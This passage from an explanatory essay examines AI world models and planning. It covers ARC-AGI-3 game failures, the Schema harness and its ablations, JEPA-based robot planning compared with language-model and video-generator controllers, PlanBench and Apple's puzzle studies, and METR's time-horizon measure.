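where r_i is its present position measured from the sun and GM sets the strength of the sun's pull. The last term is the effect of gravity. A network that sees a long stretch of orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but one that sees only the last two positions has to compute something like this term. With a long window, Liu and colleagues got networks that fitted ellipses. With a short one, they got networks that represented forces.

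So the failure was avoidable, but people had to know that recent positions were enough. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that hint. Both follow-ups also concern networks that are tiny by current standards, so they show what can go wrong inside a model but not how often it does in Astra.

Language models, too, can represent a system's structure without being able to use that representation reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a walk through a hidden grid whose cells were named with arbitrary words. The models' internal activity came to reflect the grid's layout. But when asked to apply a rule such as "two cells down" on a four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time at best. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt spelled out the coordinates. Leading models that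 reason in writing did better, though not reliably.

### Right about the move, wrong about the game

In May 2026, writing things down was not yet enough for models to do well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure across 160 runs by the two models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

- **A true local effect in a false world model.** This was the most common. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never put these together to see that it should turn the container first and then pour, to copy the target picture. In the five-cell game, this would be like noticing that the key disappears when the player steps on it, but not connecting that with the door.
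- **The wrong game from training.** GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about matching keys, for the arcade game Breakout, and spent its moves testing that idea.
- **A win without understanding.** Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this not to matter. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

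Opus tended to stick to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but went on to consider others, such as Tetris and Pong. In *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, The Decoder expected the findings to strengthen the case of critics who say that language models match patterns without understanding. That was a fair reading of those two models. ARC Prize used coding agents to find the errors and people to confirm them, but it did not publish how many of each kind it found, so it is hard to check which was most common.

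Four months later GPT-6 Astra did what Opus had failed to do in cd82. Its notes in one game listed operations it had discovered and where to click for each: "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". It could then write plans as operations instead of clicks. When ARC Prize let it run code in a sandbox, Astra built a set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for a route. In the maze game tu93, it wrote one program for finding its way and another with the rules for fighting guards before it built its model of the patrols.

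Nobody outside OpenAI can say which part of Astra's training taught it to write rules this way.

### How Schema builds a model

Schema is a harness that makes a model work like this deliberately. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe the steps, which the game ls20 illustrates:

1. **Identify the objects.** The agent writes code that turns the grid of colours into objects, such as a key, walls and a target, and keeps track of anything the current picture doesn't show.
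2. **Write the rules as a program.** Given the present state and an action, the program predicts the next picture. At this point the agent's program assumes that the key stays orange.
3. **Test the program against the past.** The harness replays every recorded move. In this case the program gets 138 of 139 right, and the exception is a move after which the key turned blue. The agent adds a rule about tiles that change the key's colour, and the program then gets all 139 right.
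4. **Plan inside the program.** A search tries sequences of moves in the simulation, which costs no moves in the real game. It examines 795 different states and finds a way to finish the level in 15 moves.
5. **Act and keep checking.** The harness makes one move at a time and compares the result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it drops the rest of the plan and returns control to the agent.

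With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games (not the hidden set), compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The model is less likely to have memorised the games because its stated training cutoff is January 2026, two months before they came out.

The checks matter because a program can run without errors and still be wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models produced 134 runnable models of games, and only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The others mostly added structure that the reference didn't have. Exact matching is a strict standard, since there may be several reasonable ways to describe a game. But replaying past moves can expose an invented rule only if some past move contradicts it. For example, after one successful trip through the five-cell game, the rule "the door opens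 on the fourth move" fits the record as well as the rule about the key does.

### Does the credit belong to the model or the tools?

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most moves.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without tests against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
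| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checks during play | 52.4% |

Every part helped, which supports those who say that symbolic tools account for much of the performance. On one level of ls20, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves. Like the taxi network, though, it made poor use of an accurate model. It needed 233 moves to finish the level, compared with 65 for full Schema, because the agent had to work out the route itself.

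The same table can support the opposite view, since the version with prose notes kept about four fifths of the full score. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found an even smaller difference. With GPT-5.5, an agent required to keep only a written description of the game scored higher than one also required to maintain a simulator. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the agent with a written description finished all 183 public levels and scored 96.0%. Requiring a simulator, simplification and tests raised the score to 98.8% but used more than three times as many tokens.

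But Rodionov let all his agents run Python, so they may have written small throwaway simulators when needed. His result therefore shows only that they didn't need to maintain one. He also ran each game only once per setup.

Astra's official scores are better evidence on this point because ARC Prize's basic harness has no code interpreter. ARC Prize mentions a code sandbox only for its separate test. Astra therefore seems able to build an adequate model of these games without needing outside software to run that model. Marcus would point out that Astra's notes are still symbols, but Astra writes them and works out what follows from them.

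Tools account for more of the success of weaker models. An interpreter applies a rule the same way on the two-hundredth move as on the first, while a model working in prose may not. But the language model still decides what the objects are and what the rules might be, and that is where Opus 4.7 went wrong in May.

Marcus's standard examples of a missing world model are illegal chess moves and losing track of objects, both of which are failures to keep a record accurate over time. The longest test of this covered here is MazeBench, a game with 256 connected rooms, which Astra played using Schema. At around move 2,600, Astra learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 moves later, after at least 20 compactions of its context, it used the same rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and the program predicted every step correctly. Astra had the stable,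 updatable record Marcus asked for, but the record was kept in a program, so the result doesn't show that Astra could follow a long chess game without one.

### Status for rule-bound systems

AI systems now have world models for games with fixed rules that an agent can explore for itself, provided that training on imitations doesn't account for the result. Astra passes the test that Chollet's foundation set, and the experiments with Schema show that an explicit, tested model improves play. Models hidden inside a network are less dependable. A network can learn an accurate map from moves alone, but whether it does depends heavily on its training data, and good predictions aren't enough to show that it has.

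The absence of chance in these games matters for written models too. Suppose the door in the five-cell game stuck one time in five, even for a player with the key. No program that predicts a single next state could then match the whole record, and Schema would keep sending the agent back to repair rules that were as good as such rules could be. The model would have to predict probabilities instead,

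p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

and one surprise would no longer show that it was wrong. A version of ARC-AGI-3 with a few unreliable doors would be a simple way to find out how well Astra copes with that.

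## World models of the physical world

A programmer can write down every rule of a maze but not of a kitchen, where cups slip, the light changes and the camera never shows everything. LeCun wants a network to learn from video what tends to happen next. His rivals think video generators or language models can learn enough about the physical world to run a robot. All three approaches produced new robot results in autumn 2026, but mostly with different robots, tasks and instructions.

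### Why LeCun doesn't want to predict pixels

Suppose a pencil balanced on its point is equally likely to fall left or right, and a network has to predict the picture after it falls. A pixel on the left has a true value y of 1 if the pencil lands there and 0 if it doesn't. If training penalises the squared error, (y − ŷ)², the best prediction ŷ for that pixel is the average, 0.5. The same holds on the right, so the network predicts two half-transparent pencils, which matches neither outcome.

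Modern video generators avoid this blur by choosing one possible future and drawing it, but they still have to draw every detail, including those nobody can predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the position of each blade of grass in a field. A JEPA is meant to keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore the rest.

This is a good argument about efficiency, but it assumes that what is hard to predict is also unimportant. The exact position of a cup's rim is a small detail, but it matters when a robot has to grip the cup there.

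### How a JEPA learns, and how it collapses

A JEPA has two encoders, which turn video into lists of numbers (the summaries), and a predictor. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learns like this:

1. The training software hides parts of a video clip, and the first encoder, E, summarises what is left, x.
2. The second encoder, E′, summarises the complete clip, y.
3. The predictor, P, receives the first summary and the locations of the hidden parts, and predicts their summaries.
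4. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the error, |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|, over the hidden parts.

The error is measured between summaries rather than pixels. This allows a problem that pixel prediction doesn't have, which researchers call collapse. If both encoders output zeros for every clip, the predictor can output zeros too, and the error is 0 even though the model has learned nothing.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making E′ a slowly updated average of earlier versions of E instead of training E′ directly. This works in practice, but nobody fully understands why. Another remedy is to freeze an encoder that has already learned useful summaries, though the world model then can't use any information that encoder discards.

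Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a simpler remedy that penalises summaries for being too alike:

loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg projects a batch of summaries onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. If every summary is the same, the values along each direction form a single spike, and the penalty is high. The designers have to tune only λ, whereas the closest earlier method had six settings to tune.

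LeWorldModel has just 15 million weights and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large frozen encoder. It was tested only in simulation, and French Tech Journal notes that models with pretrained encoders still do better in visually complex 3D scenes.

### Planning towards a picture

To plan, a robot needs a predictor that also takes an action as input. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 for robots, receives a picture of the finished task and then does the following:

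1. The encoder summarises the current camera picture and the goal picture.
2. The planner samples 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor gives the summary to expect after each movement, and the planner scores it by its distance from the goal's summary.
4. The planner samples again around the best movements, for ten rounds in all.
5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

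For longer plans, the planner samples sequences of movements and scores only the last predicted summary in each. The arm still makes only the first movement before the system observes the scene again, which limits the effect of a wrong prediction.

### V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories

Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. Such video shows what happens but not which motor commands caused it. Meta therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm that people operated by remote control. The clips came with the gripper's position but no description of the task or record of whether it succeeded.

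Assran and colleagues then tried the model, without training it on the tasks, on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier system trained on more than a million robot recordings. Each figure below combines ten trials from each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
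| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot video, but 20 trials is a small sample. With 16 successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The model also did better at picking up and placing a cup than at only grasping one, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp.

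The same experiment gives some support to LeCun's argument about pixels. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, after adapting it to the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many movements, so each prediction was about 150 times faster. But Cosmos is now an old model, so the comparison doesn't show how a 2026 generator would do.

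V-JEPA 2-AC had a good deal of human help. For pick-and-place tasks, researchers gave it two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The goal had to be a picture, so a robot clearing a dinner table would need a photograph of that table already cleared.

### Getting rid of the extra pictures

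Basile Terver, LeCun and colleagues studied what makes this kind of planning succeed. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), they found that the key was both to give the predictor the robot's actions and to have it predict summaries instead of pixels. Several 2026 experiments suggest intermediate goals matter just as much.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place trial when given only a picture of the final goal. To move a cup to a plate, the gripper first has to go to the cup, which may take it further from its position in the goal picture. A planner that looks only a short way ahead scores such a move as worse and doesn't choose it.

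Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. With 10 possible movements at each of 16 steps, a planner has 10^16 sequences to compare. If it first chooses among 10 options for each of 4 long strides, then among 10 movements for each of the 4 steps within a stride, it has only 10^4 + 4 × 10^4 = 50,000 sequences to compare. The paper's method works on this principle. A second predictor predicts the state after each long stride, and the state it predicts after the first stride becomes the goal for the short-range planner.

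With the second level added, the success rate rose from 0% to 70% with a cup and from 0% to 60% with a box, over 50 trials each. The low-level model was essentially the same, so the improvement comes from the second level. *PILOT* (2026) found a similar effect on another real robot. A world model alone completed no trials, but it succeeded in 55% of them once another network supplied pictures of intermediate goals.

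French Tech Journal credits AMI Labs, LeCun's company, with a 70% pick-and-place result. This is probably the April result above, but that paper came from Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown. AMI Labs' own October 2026 paper, *H-JEPA* by Zhang, Terver and colleagues, tested planning in simulation.

H-JEPA comes closer to LeCun's 2022 design because each level has its own kind of summary. In one test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The higher levels kept the robot's position without being programmed to, and lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. The robot succeeded 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. A version whose levels all shared one kind of summary did about half as well as the three-level H-JEPA, so the abstraction itself seems to help.

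More levels don't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the training recordings were too short. Zhang and colleagues also planned from real-robot video, but they didn't carry out the plans on a robot arm. So AMI Labs has good evidence for LeCun's idea of planning at several levels of detail, but not yet from a physical robot.

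#### Does a larger JEPA do better?

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell with training computation C along a curve that they could extend to larger models:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

Here E is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. Models learned to move the arm first, then to hold an object while moving, then to get round an obstacle. Only models trained with about 10^22 operations or more learned to push an object towards a target.

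The curve also shows that the largest models are already close to E on both tests, so more computation with the same data and training method won't help much. But training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered E, which suggests that the method can still improve.

The quality of the summaries matters too. On a set of robot-arm planning tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 35.2% success for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, and 86.1% for a model that represents a scene as separate objects. V-JEPA 2.1 failed every placing task. This result fits Marcus's long-held view that a world model needs records of particular things, although the records here are learned and not symbolic.

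The need for a goal picture may be the easiest limit to remove. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a planner that takes instructions such as "pick up the drink" instead. The planner completed 55 of 60 picking and placing steps on a real robot.

### Video generators that respond to actions

An interactive video generator generates each frame from the previous frames and the user's latest action, so a person can walk around in a scene as in a video game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates such scenes from a text description and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. It is a world model in the sense used here, but not in LeCun's sense.

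A robot could practise in a scene like this, or use it to test a movement before making it. But a scene can look right and still misrepresent how hard the robot must grip a glass. More realistic pictures don't fix that unless the training data shows what happens when the grip is weaker or stronger.

In 2026 developers increasingly turned video generators into robot controllers. A "world action model" predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. Developers hope that a network that can generate video of a successful grasp already contains much of what it needs to perform one. Runway's *Praxis-1* is a recent example with public weights. It has 27 billion parameters, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), and its launch partners make a humanoid for heavy lifting, an industrial arm and a warehouse packing station.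 These machines are meant for real workplaces, but the partnerships don't show how often the robots succeed there.

The Chinese company Robotera reports that its model VPP2 achieved a 58.5% success rate on real robot arms without training for the test, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026). In simulated kitchens, *CoT-WAM* (2026) reports a 61.4% success rate, up from 42.3% for a similar model without its main addition, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in pictures). If world models and vision-language models work better together, it may be wrong to treat them as competing approaches.

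### Robots run by language models

Robot developers use language models to control robots in two ways.

The older way is to take a vision-language model and train it on recordings of robots, so that it outputs movements as well as words. Physical Intelligence built its model π0.5 this way, and NVIDIA's GR00T models are similar. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it had trained on similar chores in other homes.

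The newer approach lets a general language model run the robot as an agent. The model receives camera images, issues commands through a harness and gets feedback on the results. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes AMP1, which achieves state-of-the-art results without task-specific training on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks described in words, some of which need two arms or a moving base. AMP1 got one attempt at each episode, with no demonstrations or practice. Another system, running GPT-6 Astra, scored 74.8% on these tasks. On LIBERO-PRO, another simulated test, AMP1 succeeded 95.2% of the time and beat vision-language models trained on demonstrations from that test.

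Language models can also write a robot's program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* reports that programs developed with Opus 5.5 ran a two-armed robot through eight tasks, 30 times each, and succeeded 92.1% of the time. The model was not involved during the trials. This is a strong result on physical hardware, but success on eight fixed tasks with prepared programs is little evidence of how well the approach would work on other tasks.

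If the harness includes software for locating objects and planning the robot arm's path, part of the physical knowledge is in that software and not in the language model.

There is better evidence that training can put such skills into the weights. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. The training raised its success rate from 5.4% to 37.3% on RoboLab-120, whose episodes were new to it, and from 0.4% to 39.0% on a set of long tasks it hadn't practised. As in Nvidia's experiment with logic puzzles, practice on easier tasks gave the model its first successes on harder ones. Further training that included the long tasks raised its score to 53.2%. Brockman would expect general learning to work this way, while LeCun's view gives little reason to expect it.

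### Tests of physical understanding

Researchers also test whether models can detect physically impossible events, because a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to its world model, such as a clumsy gripper. In IntPhys 2, which Meta released alongside V-JEPA 2, a model is given pairs of videos that differ only in whether an object breaks the laws of physics, for example by vanishing behind a screen. People were nearly always right, but most of the models tested in 2025 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

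Physics-IQ, also from 2025, shows a video generator the start of a real event, such as a falling object, and compares the generator's continuation with what happened. A score of 100 means the continuation matches the real event as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. The test has no human score. The best generator in the original test scored under 30, and generators that made more realistic pictures weren't reliably better at physics.

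Both sets of scores are older than Astra, Opus 5.5 and the 2026 video generators, so the gap may have closed since. They still show that realistic video is poor evidence of physical understanding, which weakens the case for treating Genie 3's convincing scenes as proof of a reliable world model.

JEPAs also have a mixed record. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumps when an object teleports, so it has learned some physical regularities without being taught physics. Meta combined V-JEPA 2's encoder with a language model, and the resulting system, with 8 billion weights, scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a test of questions about videos. It scored only 40.3% on TOMATO, another video test, which measures reasoning about how events unfold.

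### Has a JEPA beaten a leading language-based model?

On some tests, yes. The opponents in this table all build on vision-language models.

| JEPA system (2026) | Test | Its score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Real arm, placing a cup | 70% | π0.5: 68% |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Real arm, placing a box | 60% | π0.5: 36% |
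| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Real arm, grasping | 67% | π0.5: 5% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Real arm, lifting | 50% | π0.5: 0% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Real arm, picking and placing | 27% | π0.5: 53% |

The comparison is confounded because the JEPAs received a picture of the goal and π0.5 received words. Zholus and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data. If so, its 0% on lifting mostly reflects a failure to interpret the instruction.

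None of these trials is a standard benchmark. The clearest win on a standard benchmark is from *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), which scored 50.92% on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 simulated humanoid tasks, and beat GR00T N1.6. But V-JEPA Policy learns from demonstrations and outputs movements directly, so its success is evidence for JEPA's summaries, not for LeCun's claim that a robot should search through predicted consequences. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) combines both approaches by having a JEPA propose movements and then check them with its own predictions. On tasks with a lot of contact between objects, this raised the success rate from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%.

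*La-JEPA* (2026) includes the closest test to LeCun's example of clearing the dinner table, though here the robot sets the table. A real robot arm had to take two plates from a rack, put them on a table, and lay a spoon on one and a fork on the other. La-JEPA was about as good as π0.5 on average over four tasks and the best at pushing a block, but π0.5 did better with the dishes.

None of these comparisons included a frontier language model running as an agent, so beating π0.5 or GR00T doesn't show that a JEPA would beat Opus 5.5 or Astra.

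### Status, and an experiment to separate the predictions

JEPAs can now predict the effects of short movements on a real tabletop well enough to plan with, and adding a second level of prediction clearly improves the plans. Language-based systems have closed much of the gap in simulation and on prepared tasks. But no system covered here has cleared a dinner table in an unfamiliar kitchen without being trained for it, so by that test nobody has yet built a general model of the physical world.

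RoboLab-120 already makes it hard to defend LeCun's broad claim that systems built on language models can't handle new physical tasks. He can still argue that simulated objects behave too neatly, and that these systems will fail with wet glasses and stacked plates. To test this, researchers could send the same two-armed robot to 40 kitchens absent from every system's training data and have it clear the table five times in each. Every system would get the same cameras, a written instruction and a goal picture. Each would also get the same 100 hours of robot recordings, none of which show a table being cleared. Someone would move a glass halfway through each attempt.

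The test should compare four systems: a JEPA planner, a world action model, a language-model agent, and the same agent with the JEPA's predictor as an extra tool. With 200 attempts per system, a difference of 10 percentage points would be about twice the standard error, or a little less because attempts in the same kitchen tend to have similar results. If LeCun is right, the agent should do badly alone and much better with the predictor. If the predictor adds almost nothing and the agent still clears most of the tables, the language model and its harness already have what he says is missing.

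## Whether models can plan, from puzzles to projects lasting days

Planning means finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a start state to a goal. A robot that can predict the result of every movement still has to plan which movements will clear the table, and in what order. Planning inside a JEPA covers a few seconds of arm movement. Language models now attempt tasks ranging from six-move puzzles with toy blocks to projects that would take a team of people years, and they do far better when they get quick feedback that a step was wrong.

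### A plan for three blocks

Researchers have tested planning programs for decades on Blocksworld, a problem about stacking blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and it can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Here is a small example:

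```
Start       Goal
            A
C           B
A  B        C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a solver that deals with them one at a time gets into trouble. If it starts with A on B, it moves C aside and stacks A on B, but then it can't pick up B without taking A off again. If it starts with B on C, it buries A under two blocks. The shortest plan takes both parts into account from the beginning:

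1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A solver can easily find a plan for any number of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the towers. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

### Blocks in disguise

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released in 2022, tests language models on Blocksworld and some delivery problems. A disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same logic but gives the actions misleading names, so "stack" might become "overcome". According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), such a disguise tests whether models rely on common-sense knowledge and how much worse they perform when it is hidden.

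At first, disguising the names in the problems hurt the models' performance badly. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and hardly any of the disguised ones. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. Names make no difference to a planner that works from the rules, so the gap was good evidence that the models were partly recalling how people write about blocks. For the same reason, they would have failed Højer's condition for reasoning, which is that rewording a problem shouldn't change the answer.

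Some models now plan almost as well alone as they do with planning software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised delivery problem. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on its own. The paper also reports results for a system in which language models translate each problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so that ordinary planning software can solve it. Using this system changed Gemini's average by 0.1 points. GPT-5.4, however, did much worse alone than with the system, which solved every problem in three of the sets and over 90% in the fourth.

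Gemini 3 Flash did just as well without the planning software, but GPT-5.4 had depended on it. Both models are older than Astra and Fable 5.2. PlanBench has been public for years, so developers may well have trained on similar problems, both disguised and undisguised.

Harder variants lower the scores. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent running OpenAI's o3 whose plans were verified before it carried them out. On basic problems it needed 1.1 attempts on average. When the plan had to include moves that don't directly build the goal, like putting C on the table in the example above, it needed 1.7 attempts and succeeded 70% of the time. Hidden information and limits on block size lowered performance further. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) is more optimistic, and its Blocksworld problems have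 up to 477 blocks.

### One proposes, another checks

Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thought early on that language models retrieve plans instead of making them. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) he argued that even a model trained on planning problems has only turned planning into approximate retrieval from memory. But he also thought models were very good at coming up with ideas. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues proposed dividing the work:

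1. The language model suggests a plan.
2. An outside program checks the plan against the rules and the goal.
3. If the plan fails, the program tells the model what went wrong, and the model tries again.
4. The system carries out only a plan that has passed.

With the three blocks, the model might suggest picking up A first. The checker would reject this because C is on top of A, and the model could then start with C.

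If the checker is correct, every plan it accepts is correct, however unreliable the model is. But the model may never suggest a good plan. The larger limitation is that somebody has to give the checker accurate rules, which is easy for blocks and close to impossible for a restaurant. The proposal has still aged well. A coding agent that edits a program until its tests pass is doing roughly what Kambhampati recommended.

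His claim about retrieval has held up less well. A model that solves nearly all the disguised problems without a checker could still be retrieving something, but what it retrieves would have to be as general as a method.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known attack on planning by language models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Apple's researchers wanted problems that they could make larger without changing the rules, and whose every move a program could check. They chose four:

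- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Make two rows of coloured pieces change places along a line.
- **River Crossing.** Get pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone in forbidden company.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks, as above.

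Models that reason at length before answering did no better than ordinary models on small puzzles, but did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on large puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

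A tower of N disks needs 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

This is LeCun's compounding-error argument applied to a puzzle, and it could explain a collapse between 7 and 12 disks even if the model reasons the same way at both sizes.

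The models Apple tested were less accurate than this. Their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, and with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. That suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move, which would give a 0.2% chance of finishing. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less on puzzles that required more moves.

#### The replies

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the failures to the length of the output. It reports that four models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, did very well with 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the solution. The programs took under 5,000 tokens, while a full list would have had 32,767 moves. The models could evidently produce the method, but the test was preliminary, and the program appears in so many textbooks that a model could have memorized it.

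Apple's answer to the point about length is convincing for the smaller towers. With 10 disks, the first mistake usually came within 100 moves, long before a model could have run out of space. Apple left out towers of more than 12 disks to avoid that limit.

The second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is a stronger challenge to Apple's paper. It points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, so failing to solve them is not evidence against a model. On solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people. But in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when it worked a few moves at a time, which made output length much less of a constraint. Apple was therefore wrong about River Crossing but at least partly right about Tower of Hanoi.

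However, Hanoi is an odd choice for a test of planning. As the *Comment* notes, a simple rule determines every next move, so a solver that knows the rule never has to weigh alternatives. The puzzle mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without making a mistake.

#### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* showed how to prevent these slips. The task was a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate call to a language model for each move. It repeated each call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded responses that showed signs of trouble.

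Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

p^k ÷ [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

If p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per move. Over a million moves, that gives only a 34% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of four votes raises the chance to 99%. A few extra votes can therefore make the solution much more reliable, as long as the errors are independent. If every call makes the same mistake, voting won't correct it.

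The result refutes the idea that language models can't complete very long tasks. It is weak evidence about planning, because someone first has to find a way to divide the task into steps that small.

#### A robot with a symbolic planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of system on a version of Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks instead of disks. One kind was a vision-language-action model, the same kind of network as π0.5. The other used a symbolic planner to work out the order of the moves and learned only how to carry out each one. With three blocks, the symbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best vision-language-action model 34%. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the scores were 78% and zero. Training the vision-language-action model also used nearly 100 times as much energy as training the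 symbolic system.

The result is a strong illustration of Marcus's view that rules should be explicit. But the planner was given the puzzle's rules, while the network had to infer them from examples. The study also didn't test a general language model that writes the plan, which is now an obvious alternative.

### Measuring how long a task models can finish

Real projects don't come with a number of disks, so METR, the independent evaluator, measures their length by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

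1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of each length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

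where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is 12 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents usually work much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent can be far more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

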